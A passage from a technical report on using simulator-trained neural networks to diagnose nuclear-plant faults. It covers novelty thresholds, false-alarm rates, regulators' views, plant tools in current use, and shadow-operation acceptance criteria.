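The chi-squared detector flagged every boron dilution reading as abnormal, but SCOPE usually accepted the dilution as a known accident. Dilution changes the readings slowly, and the training data include small breaks that probably also stay near normal operation for a while. Load rejection was the hardest fault to distinguish from normal operation, but SCOPE detected it easily because it resembles none of the four known families.

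### Thresholds set on simulated data

A novelty score alone cannot distinguish a new fault from a known fault that the simulator reproduces badly. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) point out in *Analysis and Applications of Deep Learning with Finite Samples* that industrial data can contain both new faults and known faults that look different from the training data.

In this invented example, known faults in the simulator have an average novelty score of 0 and unknown faults an average of 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The engineer sets the threshold at 1.645 to reject 5% of known faults. In the plant, the simulation gap raises the scores of known faults by 2 but leaves those of unknown faults unchanged.

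| Situation | Known faults rejected | Unknown faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 5% | 91% |
| Plant, same threshold | 64% | 91% |
| Plant, threshold raised by 2 | 5% | 26% |

The original threshold labels most real accidents "unknown", so operators would soon learn to ignore that label. A higher threshold restores the 5% rate but misses most of the unknown faults.

SCOPE may be especially sensitive to this. Aseeri reports that known test runs lie almost exactly on the training data, with novelty scores near zero, so unknown accidents stand out in clean simulated data. But even ordinary instrument noise might push a real LOCA over such a low threshold.

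Researchers can measure the effect by running the detector, with its threshold unchanged, on known accidents from a second simulator with realistic noise and different plant settings. They should then repeat the test with unknown accidents from that simulator, because a detector that accepts everything as known would score perfectly on the first test. Until then, a novelty score is safer as a ranking than as a yes-or-no test. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* reports that its distance score ranked failed forecasts of simulated accidents well, with an AUC of 0.895, but does not recommend using the score as a safety gate.

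### What operators should do with an "unknown"

An answer of "unknown" should remove the suggested fault name from the display without delaying the crew's response. Operators do not need to know the fault to check whether the reactor has shut down, water covers the core, the steam generators are removing heat and the containment is intact. Aseeri notes that emergency procedures are built around such safety functions as well as types of fault.

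The crew should also check the instruments, because a faulty sensor can produce a combination of readings that no simulated fault contains. The display can help by listing the readings that contributed most to the novelty score. Under SCOPE's rule, a run stays rejected after a single window exceeds the threshold, so one brief instrument error could leave the crew without a diagnosis for the rest of an accident. A plant system could instead withdraw the "unknown" once the reading has been corrected, but engineers would have to recalibrate the threshold for that rule.

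A label of "unknown" does not indicate how serious the fault is. A harmless load change missing from the training data could trigger it, and so could a dangerous combination of failures. The network can also give an unfamiliar fault a familiar name. SCOPE, for example, would have labelled most boron dilutions as a pipe break or tube rupture. Operators therefore need to confirm every diagnosis with independent evidence, such as a radiation reading for a tube rupture. Attieh and colleagues describe a system by Ohga and Seki that automated part of this check by comparing the network's answer with actual valve positions and pump status. The system took considerable time to reach a diagnosis, and its database grew with every new plant configuration.

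## Deciding what the diagnosis may be used for

A diagnosis that is accurate enough for one purpose can be dangerous for another. If a network wrongly blames a drain valve in the turbine hall, a technician wastes an hour. If it names the wrong steam generator in a tube rupture and the crew believes it, they may isolate a healthy generator and keep the leaking one in use. Engineers therefore need to decide what people or machines will do with the diagnosis before they can say how good it must be.

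### Four uses, ranked by consequence

| Use | Wrong diagnosis | Late diagnosis | Missing diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance advice | staff inspect healthy equipment or postpone work on faulty equipment | the plant loses output for longer, or the damage grows | staff depend on routine inspections, as before |
| Operator advice in a disturbance | the crew may follow the wrong procedure | the crew has already decided, and a conflicting answer distracts them | the crew works without help, but may take silence as reassurance |
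| Automatic control | equipment responds to a fault that does not exist | the response no longer suits the state of the plant | the controller carries on as if the plant were healthy |
| Protection | the reactor trips needlessly, or a necessary action does not happen | the action comes after the plant has passed a safety limit | only other protection, if there is any, can act |

The Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) rank uses in a similar way in their joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). They place each AI system on two scales, how serious a failure would be and how independently of people the system operates. The most demanding cases are systems whose failure would be serious and whose output nobody has time to check.

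Staff usually have time to check maintenance advice before acting on it. For example, a technician can look at a valve before closing it. Advice to do less maintenance is riskier. The regulators describe an AI system that analyses a turbine's maintenance data and recommends dropping some tasks. If turbine trips then become more frequent, so do reactor trips, and the safety systems have to operate more often. A network that only suggests extra inspections needs little more evidence than a record of how often staff found the suspected fault. Using a network to replace inspections also requires evidence that it rarely misses faults the inspections would have found.

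An experiment by NRC staff shows how hard that can be. In *Investigation of Machine Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring of Boiling Water Reactor* (2025), Villarreal, Matrachisia and colleagues used a full-scope simulator to train one network to detect faults in the two pumps that recirculate water through the core, and another to classify them. The networks received seven readings and learned three faults for each pump: a runaway, an upper seal failure and a lower seal failure. Both performed well on these but worse on a new fault, a leaking heat exchanger tube, because the seven readings contained too little information about it.

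Even the good results came from fairly easy tests. Villarreal and colleagues simulated each fault at 500 severities, 0.1 percentage points apart, and split the runs at random between training and testing, so nearly every test run was close in severity to a training run of the same fault. The record of normal operation covered about four hours. Even if a detector raised no false alarms in four new hours, its false alarm rate could still be as high as 18 a day, at 95% confidence.

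For operator advice, the evidence has to cover each fault that leads to a different emergency procedure. It should include runs from a second, validated code; realistic instrument errors; faults absent from the training data; and accuracy at fixed times after the fault begins. The time the crew has to check the advice matters as much as its accuracy, because advice they must follow within seconds is effectively automatic control. At Ginna the crew needed about 15 minutes to confirm which steam generator was leaking, so a suggestion after two minutes would have left them time to look for a radiation reading that supported it.

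For automatic control, conventional equipment can limit what the network can do. Suppose a network wrongly diagnoses a failed level gauge on a steam generator, and the feedwater controller switches to another gauge. The controller could then overfill the steam generator or let it run low. A simple limiter could prevent the feedwater flow from changing by more than a few per cent, whatever the network's output. Engineers would then have to show that every action within the limits is safe, which they can do with ordinary analysis. They would also have to test the network and controller together, because each control action changes the network's next readings, and fault recordings made without such actions don't include this effect.

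Protection has the least to gain from a diagnosis. In the AP1000's safety analysis, the control rods begin to drop within about two seconds of a trip signal, and the signal needs only a reading beyond its setpoint, not the name of a fault. Fang and colleagues' network uses two minutes of readings. The evidence would also be very hard to obtain. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails in no more than a share q of accidents, engineers need

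n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

representative tests without a single failure. For one failure in 1,000, n is about 3,000. A simulator could supply 3,000 runs, but they would share its errors. According to CNSC, ONR and NRC, nobody can yet calculate how likely an AI component is to fail. No evidence available today would therefore justify a neural network as a reactor's only protection against an accident.

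### How many false alarms a day

A small false-alarm rate can produce many alarms. Ohemeng and Sheldon's chi-squared detector had a rate of 0.98% on NPPAD's normal readings. A check every 10 seconds makes 8,640 checks a day, so

8,640 × 0.0098 ≈ 85 false alarms a day

or one every 17 minutes. Because the rate comes from a small test, the true number could be anywhere from 2 to 460 a day.

A common remedy is to sound the alarm only after several positive checks in a row. If *N* is the number of checks a day, *p* the false-alarm rate, *m* the number of positive checks required, and *c* the probability that one false positive is followed by another at the next check, then

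false alarms per day = N · p · (1 − c) · c^(m−1)

An uninterrupted series of positive checks counts as one alarm. If the checks are independent, *c* is the same as *p*. In each column below, the detector wrongly flags the same 85 checks a day:

| Positive checks required | Independent checks | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 42 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 21 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 0.008 (one in four months) | 11 | 6.9 |
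| 6 | practically none | 1.3 | 5.0 |

Requiring three positive checks in a row almost eliminates false alarms if the checks are independent, but removes less than a fifth of them if the checks are strongly correlated. Plant readings ten seconds apart are strongly correlated because large masses of water and metal change temperature slowly. If warm cooling water pushes the condenser pressure over a threshold, the pressure may stay there all afternoon, and six positive checks in a row are then no more informative than one. Including warm days in the normal data is the better remedy for such alarms. Engineers should measure *c* on recordings from their own plant before they rely on repeated checks.

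Requiring several positive checks in a row also delays real alarms. The chi-squared detector flagged 70.6% of readings in NPPAD's load rejections. If the checks were independent, requiring three positive checks in a row instead of one would raise the average wait for an alarm from 14 seconds to 63 seconds.

Operators can take alarms seriously only if enough of them are real. Suppose a plant has two real disturbances a year. With 84 false alarms a day, about one alarm in 15,000 would be real. If an alarm required three independent checks in a row to detect a disturbance, there would be about three false alarms a year, so two alarms in five would be real. For this reason, Blakely fixes the false-alarm rate first and compares detectors at that rate. Area-under-the-curve scores also count thresholds that no operator would choose.

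### What regulators have published

The 2024 paper by three regulators, CNSC, ONR and NRC, directly covers an AI adviser in the control room, though it is neither a requirement nor guidance. No standard exists for such a system. The regulators consider it reasonable to expect the plant owner to apply existing standards for control rooms, software and safety classification, identify where they do not fit, and manage the remaining risk, which could be done with a conventional system that limits the effect of a failure. The regulators also recommend the simplest technology that meets the need, which favours trying a method like the chi-squared detector before a deep network.

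Much of the regulators' advice on data applies to networks trained on simulators. They say owners should know which conditions the training data covered and consider those limits before using a model elsewhere. They warn that a model may perform differently in real operation than in tests, and that retraining can introduce new biases. They also doubt that testing alone can provide significant assurance for most AI systems, because a complex system has too many internal states to test.

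The regulators worry that the people overseeing the system may trust it too little or too much. Operators trust their gauges because the gauges are predictable and a second instrument usually reveals a fault. A neural network has neither advantage. If it is nearly always right, the crew may stop checking it and so cease to be an effective backup. The regulators suggest showing the system's uncertainty, training staff to recognise its failures, and keeping them qualified to do the job without it.

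The Southwest Research Institute assessed for the NRC whether existing US rules suit AI. Its 2024 report covered the NRC's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. In November 2026, the NRC summarised the assessment as finding the framework generally sufficient, though more guidance may help in some areas. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the assessment found potential gaps in 71 guides, most often those on periodic testing, monitoring and reporting. Most regulations require an action without specifying that a person must carry it out. Exceptions include emergency core cooling calculations, for which the rules require physics-based models.

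The assessment also covers whether training data are sufficient and represent a range of plant conditions. It recommends that an AI system recognise inputs very different from its training data and keep its errors from spreading. For a diagnostic network, recognising such inputs means detecting unknown faults, which current methods do unreliably.

The NRC has moved towards guidance rather than new rules. In early 2025 it was considering more specific requirements, according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025). That September, *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) reported that an NRC working group placed new rules among its least preferred options, along with making no changes and relying on industry standards. The group preferred to let each subject area choose a suitable form of guidance, from a desk guide for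 inspectors to a general regulatory guide on AI. It was considering recommendations that included a pilot programme and guidance on data quality, testing for rare events and fail-safe design.

The NRC has also tried out a review. Vilim, Munson and Dennis (2025), in *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?*, describe a mock application for a system that diagnoses faults in the sodium purification equipment of a test facility at Argonne National Laboratory. It combines a physical model with probabilistic reasoning, so it is not a neural classifier, but most of the reviewers' questions would apply to one:

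- How did the developers divide the data for training, tuning and testing?
- How does accuracy vary with each input, and what happens when a faulty sensor is removed?
- What performance must the system reach before deployment?
- How did they set the detection threshold, and how will they know when to recalibrate?
- How does the diagnosis fit into existing maintenance procedures?

Many published studies could not answer the last three questions. The review's report was still a draft in March 2026, according to the agenda in NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*.

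The NRC is exploring a graded approach to equipment monitoring. *Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers* (Iyengar, 2026) lists four factors that would determine how closely the regulator examines a system: the component's importance to safety, whether the software describes, diagnoses or predicts, the consequences of a failure, and the maturity of the technology. A neural network that diagnoses feedwater heaters would probably need more scrutiny than an established method, but much less than a network that monitors an emergency pump. Idaho National Laboratory (2025) examined for the NRC how continuous monitoring could meet the testing rules for safety-related components like that pump.

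According to Dennis, the IAEA's ISOP network has a working group on AI. The network brings together utilities, regulators, vendors and laboratories to support innovation at existing plants and those due to open within about five years.

### What plants use now

The AI tools that have spread fastest in US plants search documents rather than diagnose faults. This year nearly all of the country's 94 reactors received an offer to integrate AI into their operations, and most accepted, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). The product, Atomic Canyon's assistant NIVA, answers questions using regulations and industry guidance and finds relevant reports of past events, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026). In August, a troubleshooting assistant was still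 in development, with a pilot planned for later in the year. Wide use of NIVA is therefore no evidence that plants trust a neural network to diagnose a disturbance.

Fault diagnosis is already in service on the turbine side, although the leading example relies mainly on physics. The French company Metroscope described its software at the meeting where Iyengar spoke. A physical model calculates what each sensor in the steam cycle should read under current operating conditions if the equipment were in its best condition. The software compares the differences between the actual and calculated readings with a matrix of the effects of known faults, and estimates which combination of faults explains them and how large each fault is. It can therefore diagnose several faults at once, which an ordinary classifier cannot. A separate module uses machine learning to detect anomalies.

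Metroscope reports that more than 80 plants worldwide use its software and that its diagnoses of steam cycles are 90% reliable. Its presentation does not define reliability. If the figure means that nine diagnoses in ten are correct, a plant with five performance faults a month, which Metroscope gives as the average, would get one wrong diagnosis every two months. That rate is acceptable when the result is an unnecessary inspection, but it would be poor for advice during an accident.

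In one of the company's examples, a plant unexpectedly lost 6 MW after a start-up. The steady-state diagnosis attributed the loss to a leaking turbine drain but could not identify the valve. A second model, which followed valve positions during the start-up, found three drain valves that had stayed open. Closing the problem valve recovered the 6 MW and confirmed the diagnosis. Using diagnoses for maintenance can thus supply the labelled plant data that researchers lack, though only for faults that a plant can safely run with for a while.

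Other services combine software with human judgement. Curtiss-Wright, an American supplier, told the same meeting about a power plant where software detected a rise of about 20 °F (11 °C) in a bearing's oil temperature. The control system showed the oil pump as running, but staff found that the pump had caused the rise by tripping without an alarm.

*Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) reports that in September 2026, in a test on a research reactor, engineers at Purdue University became the first in the United States to adjust a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time. The test provides little evidence about automatic action based on a diagnosis, because adjusting the power of a healthy reactor is a different task from recognising a fault and responding to it.

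### How fast to move

The case for moving faster is strongest for maintenance. Ordinary alarms often sound only when equipment is close to failure, while software can detect a small leak weeks earlier, and someone can check its advice before acting. Delay also has drawbacks. CNSC, ONR and NRC expect that AI could reduce errors and keep people out of hazardous areas. Dennis notes that without guidance, it is hard for applicants and reviewers to tell whether an application is complete. Plants that wait for industry standards may wait a long time, because the three regulators did not expect any for nuclear AI in the near future.

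Supporters can also point out that control room crews under pressure have misread events that a computer might have recognised. At Three Mile Island, for example, a correct diagnosis on a screen might have stopped the operators from turning off the emergency pumps.

But a network trained on ordinary pipe breaks could have misdiagnosed that accident too, and its wrong answer would have strengthened the crew's mistaken belief. This risk is the main argument for caution. Simulator-trained networks are apparently still untested on real accidents at power reactors, and the simulation gap can make them give wrong answers with high confidence. Accidents are also so rare that operating experience would be slow to expose a bad diagnostic, possibly doing so only during an actual accident.

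These arguments mostly concern different uses. Plants have good reason to adopt turbine-side diagnostics now, and little reason to connect a neural network to the protection system. Using a network to advise operators is disputed, and much depends on whether crews would notice a wrong diagnosis. Plant owners can test this on their training simulators by giving some crews a mixture of correct and incorrect diagnoses and comparing their decisions with those of crews given none. A regulator would learn more from this experiment than from a small improvement in the network's accuracy.

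### Shadow operation and acceptance criteria

A network that has passed its tests on stored plant data can begin shadow operation, in which its diagnoses are recorded but not shown to operators. The network is best connected to the plant by a one-way link that physically cannot carry signals back. Staff compare the diagnoses with maintenance findings and the control-room log, and leave the network unchanged during the trial.

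The owner should fix the acceptance criteria before the trial starts, because it is easy to excuse a failure afterwards as a special case. Here is an illustrative set for operator advice:

| Criterion | Limit | Evidence that meets it at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | at most one a month | none in 90 days of shadow operation |
| Correct diagnosis within two minutes, for each fault | at least 95% of cases | 59 correct out of 59 runs from an independent code |
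| One faulty sensor | correct or withdrawn diagnosis in at least 95% of cases | 59 out of 59 runs for each sensor |
| Unknown faults | no familiar name in at least 80% of cases | 14 out of 14 runs for each withheld fault |

These tests are demanding because they allow no failures. A trial that permits one false alarm would have to last 142 days to support the same limit. The confidence levels also apply only to conditions like those in the test. Ninety days of winter operation do not show how the network would perform in summer, and runs from an independent code show only how it would perform in a plant that behaves like that code.

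Shadow operation mainly tests how often the network raises false alarms. If a plant trips once a year, a two-year trial includes only two trips, although owners of similar plants could pool their results.

The limits on using a diagnosis should follow from the consequences of a mistake, which Vilim and colleagues list as a subject for future work. They also observe that the most accurate model may not make the safest system. Suppose, as an invented example, that network A is wrong in 1% of disturbances and the crew notices 90% of its mistakes. The crew then acts on a wrong diagnosis in 0.1% of disturbances. Network B is wrong in 0.5% of disturbances, but the crew trusts it more and notices only half of its mistakes. They then act on a wrong diagnosis in 0.25% of disturbances, 2.5 times as often as with network A, even though network B is more accurate.

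Operator training therefore has to include wrong diagnoses by the network. In simulator exercises, instructors can make the network misdiagnose a tube rupture as a LOCA, give no diagnosis, or change its diagnosis halfway through. Crews should learn to state their own diagnosis before looking at the network's, and then to check the network's against independent evidence. If a radiation monitor's reading led the network to a wrong diagnosis, that reading cannot be used to confirm it. Crews should also practise regularly without the network so that they can manage when it is unavailable.

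Once the diagnosis appears in the control room, the existing protection must remain unchanged. The network should have no means of blocking a trip, changing a setpoint or silencing an alarm. The owner also should not use the network to justify removing an instrument or reducing the crew, because the safety case would then depend on the network.

### Revalidation after changes

Approval applies to one version of the network in one state of the plant. CNSC, ONR and NRC distinguish data drift, in which the original data no longer represent current operation, from model drift, in which the model no longer represents the process itself. Some changes arrive on a known date, so the owner can plan the tests:

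| Change | What may differ | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Refuelling | the core's response to temperature, instrument calibration | false alarms in the new cycle, simulated faults with the new core data |
| Plant modification | flows, setpoints, valve behaviour | the simulator against the new design documents, all faults that involve the changed system |
| Retraining | any diagnosis, including those for faults not in the new data | the complete set, with the old and new versions side by side |

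Retraining needs the widest test because a network that learns a new turbine fault can get worse at diagnosing a tube rupture, as with fine-tuning. This may not be visible in an average score, so staff should look for individual runs that the old version diagnosed correctly and the new one does not.

Gradual changes do not happen on a specific date, so the owner also needs limits for withdrawing the network, such as two false alarms in a month or a steady rise in its novelty scores during normal operation. A withdrawn or altered network can go back to shadow operation while staff repeat the tests. The crew will lose little during this time if they have kept practising without the network.
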